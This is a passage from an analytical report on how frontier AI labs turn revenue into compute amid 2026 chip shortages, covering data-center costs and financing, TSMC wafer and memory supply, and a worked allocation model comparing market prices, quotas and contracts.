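# Converting revenue into compute when AI chip supply is rationed

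## From revenue to working chips: the chain of purchases

*Frontier labs*, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need enormous amounts of computing power to train new models and run existing ones for customers. *Compute* here means working AI chips in data centers that have electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Until recently they paid for it mainly with investors' money, but a growing share now comes from revenue. In 2026, supply falls short of what buyers want at the going price, especially for advanced processors and memory. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated that demand for AI output was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it was growing 3.4-fold.

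A lab that earns more than its rivals can outspend them, but it is less clear how much more compute the extra money will buy. Suppose a lab earns an extra $10 billion in a year. For it to get more working chips, some company must have a building with a power connection, a chip designer must deliver servers to that building, and factories must have made the processors and memory on machines ordered years earlier. Otherwise, the lab has to get chips that someone else is using now.

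### Units and prices

The industry measures compute in gigawatts of electric power. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear plant, and Quartz (2026) reported that five data centers of at least that size were due to start up in 2026. A data center's stated gigawatts usually cover only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add about 14% in Epoch AI's cost model of a 1 GW data center, so "a one-gigawatt site" can mean one gigawatt for computing or one gigawatt in total.

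Gigawatts measure electricity, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the chips going into data centers in 2026 do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Two labs with equal gigawatts can therefore have very different computing speeds if one bought its chips later. The alternative unit is the *H100-equivalent*, which expresses any chip's speed as a number of H100s, the Nvidia processor that dominated AI around 2023.

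Building a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $50 billion, the figure Dylan Patel gave in an earlier interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026). Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers uses $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported estimates of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia, and Bernstein suspected that Nvidia was already pricing in more expensive future chips. Some of the variation comes from what each estimate includes. By August, Patel was saying that the usual $40–50 billion covers only servers and networking. Buildings are extra, and the property firm JLL, in a forecast that another Quartz article (2026) cited, expected data center construction to average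 $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, or $11.3 billion per gigawatt. So $50 billion is a fair round number, but probably low for the newest chips once buildings are included.

Renting a gigawatt cost $10–13 billion a year according to the March interview and $10–15 billion according to the August one. Owning and running it costs less, about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, but that figure depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. It falls to about $7 billion if they last seven years and rises to $13 billion if they last three. In the three-year case, an owner who had rented out the chips for $10 billion a year would lose money, which is one reason owners want long contracts.

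What does the extra $10 billion buy, then? At these rents, between two-thirds of a gigawatt and a whole one, for one year. In the other unit, Dylan Patel reported labs paying up to $2.40 an hour for an H100 in early 2026, a price at which $10 billion rents about 475,000 of them for a year. But most new capacity comes on contracts of around five years, and a five-year lease on a full gigawatt is a promise to pay $50–75 billion. A lab that earned the $10 billion once, and spread it over such a lease, could afford 0.13 to 0.2 GW. To keep the larger amount it has to earn the extra $10 billion every year. (It also has to serve the customers who paid it, which takes compute.)

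### Who pays whom, and how far ahead

The lab's money goes first to a cloud or data-center company. This may be a *hyperscaler*, a giant such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a *neocloud*, a smaller firm like CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. A typical neocloud signs a customer before it builds the capacity, then uses the signed commitment to borrow the money for construction. Because of this order, which Dylan Patel stressed, the lab's $10 billion serves mainly as evidence that it will be able to pay rent later. Meta and SpaceX are exceptions because both can build from their own balance sheets and decide afterwards whether to use the chips or rent them out.

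*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's deals is financed. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors, and Broadcom has promised to absorb part of the loss if Anthropic defaults. Five other project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for the chips. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents the data centers and Anthropic pays Fluidstack, with Google backing the rent payments. When Anthropic announced the program in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and lenders went on to supply nearly $50 billion.

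Clouds and vehicles like this one buy from the chip designers. Nvidia is by far the largest, with revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. The main alternatives are Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's accelerators. Switching brands only partly helps a lab that cannot get the chips it wants, because the designers depend on the same manufacturer. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) found that all the main AI chip families were moving in 2026 to a single generation of technology, the N3 process of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, on silicon discs called wafers.

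The designers in turn pay TSMC for wafers, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside each processor. They also pay TSMC, or specialists such as Amkor and SPIL, for the packaging that joins the processor and memory. Dylan Patel counted about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers of an older process and 170,000 memory wafers for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation that began shipping in volume in 2026.

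Buyers at this level commit early to large orders that they cannot cancel, sometimes with deposits. In March Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals with the memory makers, and by August its memory commitments had reached $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Schilling reported in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* that its total supply commitments were $390 billion by November. That is about ten months of Nvidia's sales at that quarter's pace. Even with this spending, new capacity arrives slowly. On November 17 Nvidia announced an agreement for Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates that chips sit on, to expand its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus is aiming to have the added capacity in the third quarter of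 2028.

In practice, the chain ends with the toolmakers. TSMC and the memory makers buy machines from several of them, and the hardest to replace is ASML. The Dutch company is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. Each tool costs $300–400 million, and ASML makes about 70 a year. Dylan Patel calculated how many are needed to produce a gigawatt of chips. An N3 wafer passes through an EUV tool about 20 times, so the 55,000 N3 wafers needed for a gigawatt require 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A tool that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes just under 600,000 passes a year. Roughly three and a half tools, costing about $1.2 billion, can therefore supply one gigawatt of new chips each year. The data center that houses those chips costs $50 billion.

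At that ratio, a small fraction of the labs' spending would pay for many more tools. The shortage persists partly because a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data center often takes less than one. It also persists because each supplier makes its own forecast, and in Dylan Patel's account most of them plan for somewhat less than their customers say they need, having lived through earlier busts. A lab's demand therefore shrinks on its way down the chain and arrives late. No lab pays ASML directly, so its extra revenue reaches the toolmaker only if every company in between decides to pass the order on.

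Companies arrange power and buildings in parallel with these purchases, on a separate schedule. According to Dylan Patel, a large part of the roughly $180 billion that Google planned to invest in 2026 was going to data centers for 2027 and deposits for gas turbines due in 2028 and 2029.

The lab with a new $10 billion is therefore late to every one of these purchases. In the next few months it can take over chips whose leases are ending, or buy capacity from a company that built it without a customer. For anything bigger it has to sign now and wait. *The Compute Crunch*, by Ojha, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the wait for a data center at a year or two. Anthropic therefore had to choose its 2027 compute at the start of 2026, when its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year. If Amodei had assumed that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, he could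 have signed for $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, but being wrong would have been ruinous. The compute a lab has today therefore reflects its forecasts and willingness to take risks a year or two ago as much as its current income.

### The loop from revenue to compute and back

Converting revenue into compute matters because it may be part of a cycle in which revenue buys compute, compute helps to make better models, and better models bring in revenue. If each step works well, the leading company can extend its lead. Dylan Patel thought this was happening by mid-2026: compute that cost Anthropic $10–15 million per megawatt was bringing in as much as $50 million, and the labs could put the difference into training. Compute also limits revenue directly in the short run. Anthropic added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February 2026, and Chiam and colleagues judged that it would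 have added more with more chips. Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia said the same of AI companies in general in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026).

Still, each step in this chain holds only loosely. Labs can buy compute with investors' money as well as revenue. Early in 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion, and either sum would have covered that lab's compute bill for the year. The quality of a lab's models also doesn't closely track its compute. The leading Chinese labs, ByteDance aside, have 100–200 megawatts at most, and Dylan Patel considered them not far behind labs with many times as much. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who conducted both interviews (no relation to Dylan), noted that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year while the labs' compute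 only tripled. That gap has to result in higher profit margins, more expensive compute or a larger share of chips serving customers, and he believed all three were happening.

People disagree about how a supply limit affects this circle, and I don't expect one answer to hold for every purchase in the chain.

 

If the labs' extra spending mostly raises chip prices, it buys little additional compute, and their profits pass to Nvidia, the memory makers and whoever owns spare chips. If scarce chips go to the highest bidder, the labs with the most revenue can buy more compute and use it to earn still more. Dwarkesh Patel argued for the second outcome. He suggested that an H100 that could do a human software engineer's job might rent for over $250,000 a year, some 15 times the spot price in mid-2026, and that a newcomer without revenue could hardly compete at such prices. His argument depends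 on the leading labs continuing to earn more per chip than anyone else, and on chip owners being willing to sell. Dylan Patel, who broadly shared the view, doubted both conditions. Labs that hold back their best models, whether for safety or because of regulation, lose some of their earning power, and Google, Meta and Amazon may prefer to keep their chips.

### Whose compute goes up?

An extra dollar can raise the world's compute, the lab's own compute, or the lab's compute relative to its rivals', and it can do one of these without the others. The world's total rises only if the money leads somebody to make more chips or get them running sooner. The lab's own total can rise even if the world's doesn't, because the lab can acquire chips from others.

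Suppose two labs have 5 GW each, and one of them uses new revenue to rent another gigawatt. If the chips come from a video-app company, the first lab has 6 GW to its rival's 5, a lead of 20%. If they come from the rival, whose lease has run out, the first lab has 6 GW to the rival's 4, a lead of 50%. If the rival's revenue has also grown and it finds another gigawatt elsewhere, both have 6 GW and neither leads. If both bid for the same gigawatt, one of them gets it at a price that may use up much of the extra revenue. The first lab spent more in every case, but the world's supply of chips did not grow in the first two.

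The same divergence occurred in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents, roughly tripled. OpenAI's grew about fourfold, so its share of the total rose by about a third. Anthropic's compute probably grew faster still, which would have reduced OpenAI's lead over its closest competitor.

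## How much compute an extra dollar buys under a market price, a quota and a contract

The example of the two 5 GW labs left out how one lab's bid for more chips affects the price. If the price rises, part of the extra money goes to higher rent on chips the lab would have had anyway, and only the rest pays for additional chips. The split depends on how sellers allocate chips. They can let the price rise until demand matches supply, or hold the price and give each customer a quota. They may also have committed the chips years ago under contract.

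The small model that follows is this report's own illustration. Its numbers are round and describe no actual lab.

### One price for everyone

Suppose that labs and other users rent from a pool of F gigawatts that sellers have not yet committed to anyone. Each buyer i decides how much to spend in a year, bᵢ, and total spending is T. The pool rents out at the single price that uses it up exactly:

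p = T / F

Each buyer gets its money divided by that price:

qᵢ = bᵢ / p = F · bᵢ / T

So a buyer's share of the compute equals its share of the spending, sᵢ = bᵢ / T. Economists call this rule Kelly's mechanism, or the proportional allocation mechanism, and have mostly studied it for dividing network capacity. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) describes it as a market in which the price of a resource is the sum of the bids on it, and each bidder buys a share proportional to its bid. Nobody sells AI chips in such an auction, but the formula only assumes that every buyer pays the same price and that all the compute is sold.

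Suppose the pool is 10 GW, and lab A spends $40 billion a year, lab B $20 billion and all other users $60 billion. The price is then $12 billion per gigawatt per year, which is within the range of real rents in 2026. Lab A gets 3.33 GW, lab B 1.67 GW and the others 5 GW.

Now lab A doubles its spending to $80 billion, while lab B and the other users spend as much as before. The price rises to $16 billion per gigawatt. Lab A's compute rises to 5 GW, lab B's falls to 1.25 GW and the other users' falls to 3.75 GW. Lab A gets 1.67 GW more for its extra $40 billion, or $24 billion per additional gigawatt, which is twice the original price. About $13 billion of the extra spending goes to higher rent on its first 3.33 GW. The sellers collect $40 billion more for the same 10 GW.

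For a small increase, the gain per dollar is the derivative of qᵢ with respect to bᵢ:

dqᵢ/dbᵢ = F/T − F·bᵢ/T² = (1 − sᵢ) / p

At a fixed price p, an extra dollar would buy 1/p units of compute. But buyer i's extra spending raises the price, so it gains only (1 − sᵢ)/p, where sᵢ is its share of total spending. At $12 billion per gigawatt, an extra $1 billion would buy 83 MW if the price didn't change. Lab A, with a third of the spending, gains 56 MW, while a startup with 1% of the spending gains almost the full 83 MW. Once lab A has doubled its budget, it accounts for half the spending and the price is $16 billion per gigawatt, so another $1 billion adds 31 MW. Lab A's marginal cost per gigawatt, p/(1 − s), is $18 billion before the budget increase and $32 billion after it.

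### When a higher price brings out more supply

The calculation so far has held the pool at 10 GW, but a higher price may persuade someone to finish a data center sooner or keep old chips running longer. Let ε be the supply elasticity, the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1%. A 1% rise in price then raises total spending by (1 + ε)%, because buyers pay 1% more per gigawatt and buy ε% more gigawatts. A 1% rise in total spending therefore raises the price by 1/(1 + ε)%.

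When one buyer spends 1% more, total spending rises by sᵢ%, and the price therefore by sᵢ/(1 + ε)%. The buyer's compute is its spending divided by the price, so it rises by

1 − sᵢ / (1 + ε)

percent. This is the spending elasticity of compute. With fixed supply (ε = 0) it equals 1 − sᵢ, or 0.67 for lab A at the start. As ε grows without limit it approaches 1, because supply then expands to meet any bid at the old price and each extra 1% of spending brings 1% more compute. With ε = 1 it is 0.83.

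Here is what happens when lab A's budget doubles under each assumption. Quantities are in gigawatts, and the price is in billions of dollars per gigawatt per year.

| | Price | Pool | Lab A | Lab B | Others | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.0 | 10.0 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2 |
| After, ε = 0 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 4 |
| After, ε = 1 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 5.77 | 1.44 | 4.33 | 4 |
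| After, ε → ∞ | 12.0 | 13.3 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 5.00 | 4 |

With ε = 1, lab A gains 2.44 GW. About 1.55 GW of that is capacity that would not otherwise have existed, and the remaining 0.89 GW comes from other buyers.

Under this kind of pricing, a buyer who spends more always gets more, but each extra dollar buys less than the one before. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2018) proves this for any supply curve where the price rises with the total quantity, at a rate that never falls as the quantity grows.

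A fixed supply also limits a buyer less when the buyer's share of it is small. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had roughly 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If all the world's operating AI compute were for rent at one price, a lab of that size could raise its spending by 10% and get nearly 9% more compute, even with no new chips. But most existing compute is not for rent, and the labs take a larger share of new compute. Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40–50% in 2027.

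### Why scarcity alone leaves a relative lead intact

The last column of the table is the same in every row after the increase. Dividing one lab's compute by another's makes the price cancel:

q_A / q_B = b_A / b_B

Doubling lab A's budget doubles the ratio of its compute to lab B's, whether supply is fixed or unlimited. With unlimited supply, lab A gains 3.33 GW and lab B loses nothing. With fixed supply, lab A gains half as much and lab B's compute falls by a quarter. For small increases under fixed supply, each extra 1% lab A spends raises its compute by (1 − s)% and lowers lab B's by s%, so the ratio between them rises by 1%.

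A lab that needs 6 GW to train and serve a particular model cares about the absolute amount of compute it can get, so scarcity hurts it. A lab that wants to stay ahead of a competitor cares about the ratio of its compute to the competitor's. A tight market with a clearing price serves this second lab about as well as plentiful supply would, although it gets less compute for its money.

A lab that raises its spending gains no relative lead if its rivals raise theirs at the same rate. If labs A and B both double their budgets and supply stays fixed, the price rises to $18 billion per GW. Lab A gets 4.44 GW and lab B gets 2.22 GW, the same 2:1 ratio as before. Together they spend $60 billion more for an extra 1.67 GW, all of it taken from other users. When several labs raise their spending at the same rate, their combined share S replaces sᵢ in the elasticity. With fixed supply, a 1% increase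 in each lab's spending brings each of them 0.7% more compute if their combined share is 30%, and 0.3% more if it is 70%.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how far prices would have to rise for two labs to take most of the supply. If other users' spending per gigawatt of total supply stays constant, the price is proportional to 1/(1 − S), where S is the labs' combined share. Raising S from 30% to 70% would therefore multiply the price by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, from today's $10–15 million per megawatt to $23–35 million. Dylan Patel based his estimate on what ordinary users can earn by serving open models, and thought the labs would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute in 2028. The two ranges overlap, which is some evidence that the model is not badly wrong. The model doesn't show whether the chips' owners would sell.

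### Quotas

If the seller keeps the price at $12 billion per gigawatt and limits lab A to the 3.33 GW it bought before, lab A's extra $40 billion buys no compute. Its spending elasticity is zero, and its lead over lab B stays at 2. Lab A keeps the $40 billion, which would have gone to the sellers under a clearing price, and can spend it on salaries or on deposits for capacity in later years.

A quota on only part of the supply reduces a rich lab's lead much less. Suppose sellers allocate half the pool at $12 billion a gigawatt, in the original proportions, and sell the other half at the market price. Lab A spends $20 billion on its allocation and has $60 billion left for the open half, where lab B has only $10 billion left and the others have $30 billion. The open price rises to $20 billion a gigawatt. Lab A ends up with 4.67 GW and lab B with 1.33 GW, a ratio of 3.5, which is close to the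 4 that a fully open market would give. Even with quotas on eight of the ten gigawatts, the ratio is almost 2.9. Labs spend whatever they can't use under the quota on the supply that is still for sale, so a quota weakens a rich lab's lead substantially only if it covers nearly everything the lab could buy.

Sellers and governments may still want quotas if they doubt that the highest bidder has the best use for the chips. Martin Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), compared a market-clearing price with an equal ration for everybody. He judged each by how far it departs, in mean squared terms, from what people would buy if they all had the same income. An equal ration goes wrong by ignoring differences in need, and a price goes wrong by responding to differences in income. The advantage of the price is

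V(need) − k²p² · V(λ)

where V is the variance across buyers, λ is the value to a buyer of one more dollar, k measures how strongly demand reacts to price, and p is the clearing price. A price works better when needs differ widely, and a ration works better when incomes do. Because the clearing price enters as a square, a shortage that drives it up strengthens the case for rationing.

Buyers in the compute market have very unequal incomes, which favors quotas in this formula. But "income" and "need" are hard to separate in this market. Weitzman assumed they were unrelated, whereas a lab that lives on revenue has money partly because it uses chips well. If lab A's extra $40 billion comes from customers paying for its models, its bid is evidence of what the chips can do, while a bid funded by an investor reflects only the investor's guess.

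Weitzman's comparison also takes supply as fixed, although he cites James Tobin's argument that supply elasticity can be decisive in choosing between prices and quotas. In the worked example with ε = 1, lab A's higher bid leads suppliers to add 1.55 GW of capacity, while a quota at the old price adds none. Weitzman also noted that letting people trade their rations benefits both sides of each trade, without necessarily getting the good to those who need it most. If compute allocations could be resold, lab A could buy those of other customers, which would move the outcome back toward that of a clearing price. The premium would go to whoever held the allocations instead of to the seller.

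### Contracts, and owners who keep their chips

If each lab in the open-pool example also has 5 GW on old contracts, lab A starts with 8.33 GW to lab B's 6.67 GW, a lead of 1.25 times. After the spending increase, lab A has 10 GW and lab B has 6.25 GW, so a fourfold lead in new spending produces a 1.6-fold lead in compute. The old contracts also lower the elasticity. Only 40% of lab A's compute came from the pool at the start, so an extra 1% of spending there raises its total by 0.4 × 0.67, or about 0.27%.

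Part of this contrast arises because the comparison leaves out what the labs pay under their contracts. If each lab pays $12 billion per gigawatt for its old fleet, that is $60 billion a year, and lab A's total compute bill is $140 billion against lab B's $80 billion. Lab A then spends 1.75 times as much as lab B in total, compared with 4 times as much on new compute. The contracts only reduce lab A's compute lead from 1.75 to 1.6, by sheltering lab B's old fleet from the new price. If those fleets went back into the pool and both labs bid their full budgets, the price would settle at $14 billion per gigawatt. Lab A would still have 10 GW, but lab B would have only 5.7 GW. Total spending is usually the fairer comparison for a revenue lead, because revenue has to cover the old leases as well as the new ones.

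Equal contracts bring the labs closer to parity, while unequal ones protect the position of the lab that contracted for more compute. If only lab A had the 5 GW fleet, it would have 10 GW, eight times lab B's 1.25 GW. If only lab B had it, lab B would lead with 6.25 GW to lab A's 5 GW, even though lab A was spending four times as much in the open market.

This effect weakens as the supply of chips grows. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the pool's computing power grew 2.5-fold while the contracted fleets and each buyer's share of spending stayed the same, lab A's lead would rise from 1.6 to about 2.2. Unless a lab keeps signing new contracts, one from two years ago protects it less in a market growing this fast than in a static one.

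Some chips never reach the market. Five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. They rent out much of it, and Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but they can also keep it. Suppose the "others" in the example own their 5 GW and will not sell or rent it at any price. The two labs then compete for the remaining 5 GW. When lab A doubles its spending, the price rises from $12 billion to $20 billion, and lab A gets 4 GW and lab B 1 GW. Lab A still ends up with four times as much compute as lab B, but its small gain comes entirely from lab B. The owners keep their 5 GW and stay ahead of lab A, whereas under a clearing price they would have had 3.75 GW and lab A 5 GW.

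A chip owner's refusal to sell protects the owner but not other labs that have to rent. This matters most for Google, which owns chips and is also a frontier lab. A competitor could earn far more from AI than Google does and still not narrow Google's lead in compute.

In the opposite case, a group of users has thin margins and drops out as soon as the price passes, say, $13 billion per GW. The price would stop rising there, and lab A would get 6.15 GW for its $80 billion with no new supply. The amount of compute lab A gets can therefore depend as much on how readily other users give up their chips as on how readily factories make more.

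### Where the real market departs from the model

Compute sells at several prices at once. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) described three markets in April: short-term rental, contracts of a few months to about three years, and leases of four or five years, which AI labs dominate. The price of a new one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, while some customers were renewing old contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. In the short-term market, providers usually hold the price constant and let occupancy vary. Once they are full, a higher bid gets nothing and the chips stay with whoever came first, so the market works more like a quota than one that clears on price.

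When two labs pay different prices, lab A's compute lead equals its spending lead multiplied by p_B/p_A. If lab A pays the new $16 billion while lab B renews everything at $12 billion, a fourfold spending lead yields only a threefold compute lead. A larger buyer can also pay less than a smaller one, which widens its compute lead. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), reported that SpaceX had cut the rent it charges for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to $10–12. That matched the rate for the large clusters serving Anthropic and Google, so small renters had previously been paying perhaps a quarter to a half more.

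The shortage also varies over time. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), relaying The Information, reported that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. It attributed the drop to a US export order that had left a short-term surplus of chips in the country, more expensive financing, and delays in building data centers. A few days later, The Information published *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, so even contracted compute can return to the market. In the model, a looser market lowers the price for both labs and doesn't change the ratio between them. With contracts, it can reverse the advantage of having signed early, since a lab that committed to five years at the peak now pays more per chip than a rival that waited.

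The model also assumes that each lab spends its budget without considering that its own bids raise the price. A lab that did consider this would stop buying when another gigawatt was worth less than p/(1 − s) to it. At the starting prices, that threshold is $18 billion for lab A and $14.4 billion for lab B. The larger lab would limit its purchases more, so its lead would narrow. Johari and colleagues showed that when supply is elastic, this behavior reduces the combined benefit to buyers and sellers by at most 34% of the maximum possible. An earlier result puts the limit at 25% when supply is fixed. Both limits apply only to the total benefit, so they don't show how the labs would compare.

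For labs in 2026 this is probably a minor correction. Anthropic's peak revenue of $50 billion a year per gigawatt of inference compute is well above lab A's marginal cost of $18 billion or even $32 billion, so a lab in that position would want to keep buying until its budget ran out. Adding budget limits to a model can overturn its results. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) found that limiting buyers' money drastically changed how Kelly's mechanism compared with a leading alternative.

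The assumption that spending does not depend on compute is less plausible over periods longer than a year, because compute also brings in revenue. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) compared OpenAI's annualized revenue of just over $20 billion in 2025 with its compute of about 1.9 GW, which gives about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. It used the same ratio to project annualized revenue of roughly $100 billion by the end of 2028, assuming that data centers open as planned and enough customers pay.

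At OpenAI's 2025 ratio, lab A's additional 1.67 GW would bring in about $17.5 billion a year and cost $40 billion, so lab A would need investors to cover the difference. It breaks even at $24 billion in yearly revenue per gigawatt. If all the new compute served customers at Anthropic's peak rate of $50 billion per gigawatt, it would bring in $83 billion, and lab A could bid more the following year. The higher price leaves lab B with 0.42 GW less compute. At Anthropic's peak rate, that reduces lab B's yearly revenue by about $21 billion, slightly more than its entire original bid.

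## How fast the supply of wafers, memory and packaging can grow

The worked example used supply elasticities of 0, 1 and infinity. The realistic value depends on the input and on how long a buyer can wait. Memory makers can switch existing lines from one product to another, so a higher bid may bring more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) within about a year. A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build, and expanding the supply of lithography tools takes longer.

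Electricity also limits growth, but on its January 2026 earnings call TSMC's management described the company's own wafer supply as AI's main bottleneck. Management reasoned that the big cloud companies had planned their power five or six years earlier (StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*).

### Logic wafers

The AI building boom began in late 2022, yet TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, as Chiam and colleagues pointed out. Phones and PCs accounted for most N3 demand until 2026. Then all the main AI chips moved to N3 at about the same time, and demand exceeded capacity. In SemiAnalysis's March 2026 model, AI processors and their accompanying CPUs and networking chips take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

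TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that TSMC had raised N3 capacity to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 and still could not meet demand. Dylan Patel's figure for Nvidia's Rubin chips is 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt. On that basis, a year's output at TSMC's new capacity is enough for about 36 GW, and the part that goes to AI is enough for about 21 GW. By Patel's later count, the world is adding about 30 GW in 2026. This exceeds 21 GW partly because Nvidia is still shipping more of its previous generation, Blackwell, than of Rubin, and Blackwell uses an older process.

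TSMC can't simply start more wafers because it has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space it needs before it can install more machines. Chiam and colleagues expected this to keep supply below demand for two years. To increase output in the meantime, TSMC is running its N3 lines above their nominal capacity and moving some processing steps to other fabs. It said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it is also converting tools from its older N5 process.

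When Google asked for more wafers around the end of 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026, according to Dylan Patel. Patel said he reconstructed the episode from supply-chain data, so the figure is uncertain. But Google can outspend almost anyone, and it apparently could not buy more than that.

In July, TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow slightly more than 40% in dollars. By October it was on course for 44% growth, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). TechNode reported 3nm prices rising 15% in the second half of the year, so some of that growth reflects higher prices, and wafer volume cannot have exceeded the July plan by much.

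Money can increase supply more over two years than in the short term. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April that it was making an exception for N3. According to the research firm TrendForce, a new fab in Tainan, Taiwan, is due to start in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the second half, and one in Japan in 2028. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that TSMC added another Tainan fab to its plans in October, with production due in the first half of 2028. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* forecast that supply would stay tight for about three years even with the first three fabs.

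The amounts are much larger over five years. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion in July, and it plans 13 more leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan. It also added $100 billion to its Arizona program, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei would not give a schedule for the Arizona spending, saying it depends on the market. He said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and reach high volume.

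#### Taking wafers from phones

Until the new fabs open, most extra AI wafers have to come from other products. Phones are the obvious candidate. They account for about 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, roughly a fifth of output at the spring rate, and costlier memory is reducing phone sales. Chiam and colleagues worked out what a transfer would yield:

| Share of phone N3 wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin chips | or extra Google TPU v7 chips |
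|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the smaller transfer would supply enough chips for 0.4 GW and the larger one enough for 2 GW. An extra 2 GW would be a useful gain for any one lab, since it equals all the compute OpenAI had at the start of 2026, but it is about 7% of the year's additions worldwide. Those 2 GW of chips would also need about 340,000 DRAM wafers for memory.

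This source of wafers shrinks quickly. By 2027, AI already uses 86% of N3, leaving only 14% that could be shifted from phones and ordinary CPUs.

#### Older factories

Another possibility is to make AI chips on older processes that TSMC no longer struggles to supply. In the March interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested going back to 7nm, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and accepting fewer transistors per wafer. Dylan Patel thought this might happen if compute became valuable enough, but not on a large scale. Large models run across many chips, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighboring chips, and far more slowly between racks. Splitting the same work over more, weaker chips requires more of the slow transfers.

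His main example doesn't fully support him. He noted that Blackwell runs some models about 20 times as fast as its predecessor, Hopper, although its raw computing speed is only two or three times as high. But he also says the two chips use the same process node, so design and networking must explain the gap. A modern design on 7nm could recover some of that gain, but it would use more electricity, and somebody would have to design it first. Older fabs therefore look more like backup capacity for the late 2020s than a way to relieve the shortage in 2027.

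### Memory

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary kind of memory chip. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, rising to nearly four times with HBM4, the version used in Rubin.

That ratio sets the price at which a memory maker is willing to switch. Suppose a wafer of HBM holds 1/k as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. If processing costs were equal, the maker would earn the same from either when

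price of HBM per bit = k × price of DRAM per bit

Dylan Patel roughly estimates that ordinary DRAM cost $3–4 per gigabyte before the shortage and $12 in March 2026. With k = 3, the break-even price of HBM therefore rose from $9–12 per gigabyte to $36. With k = 4, the March 2026 break-even price is $48. The true break-even price is higher because stacking adds cost and spoils some chips.

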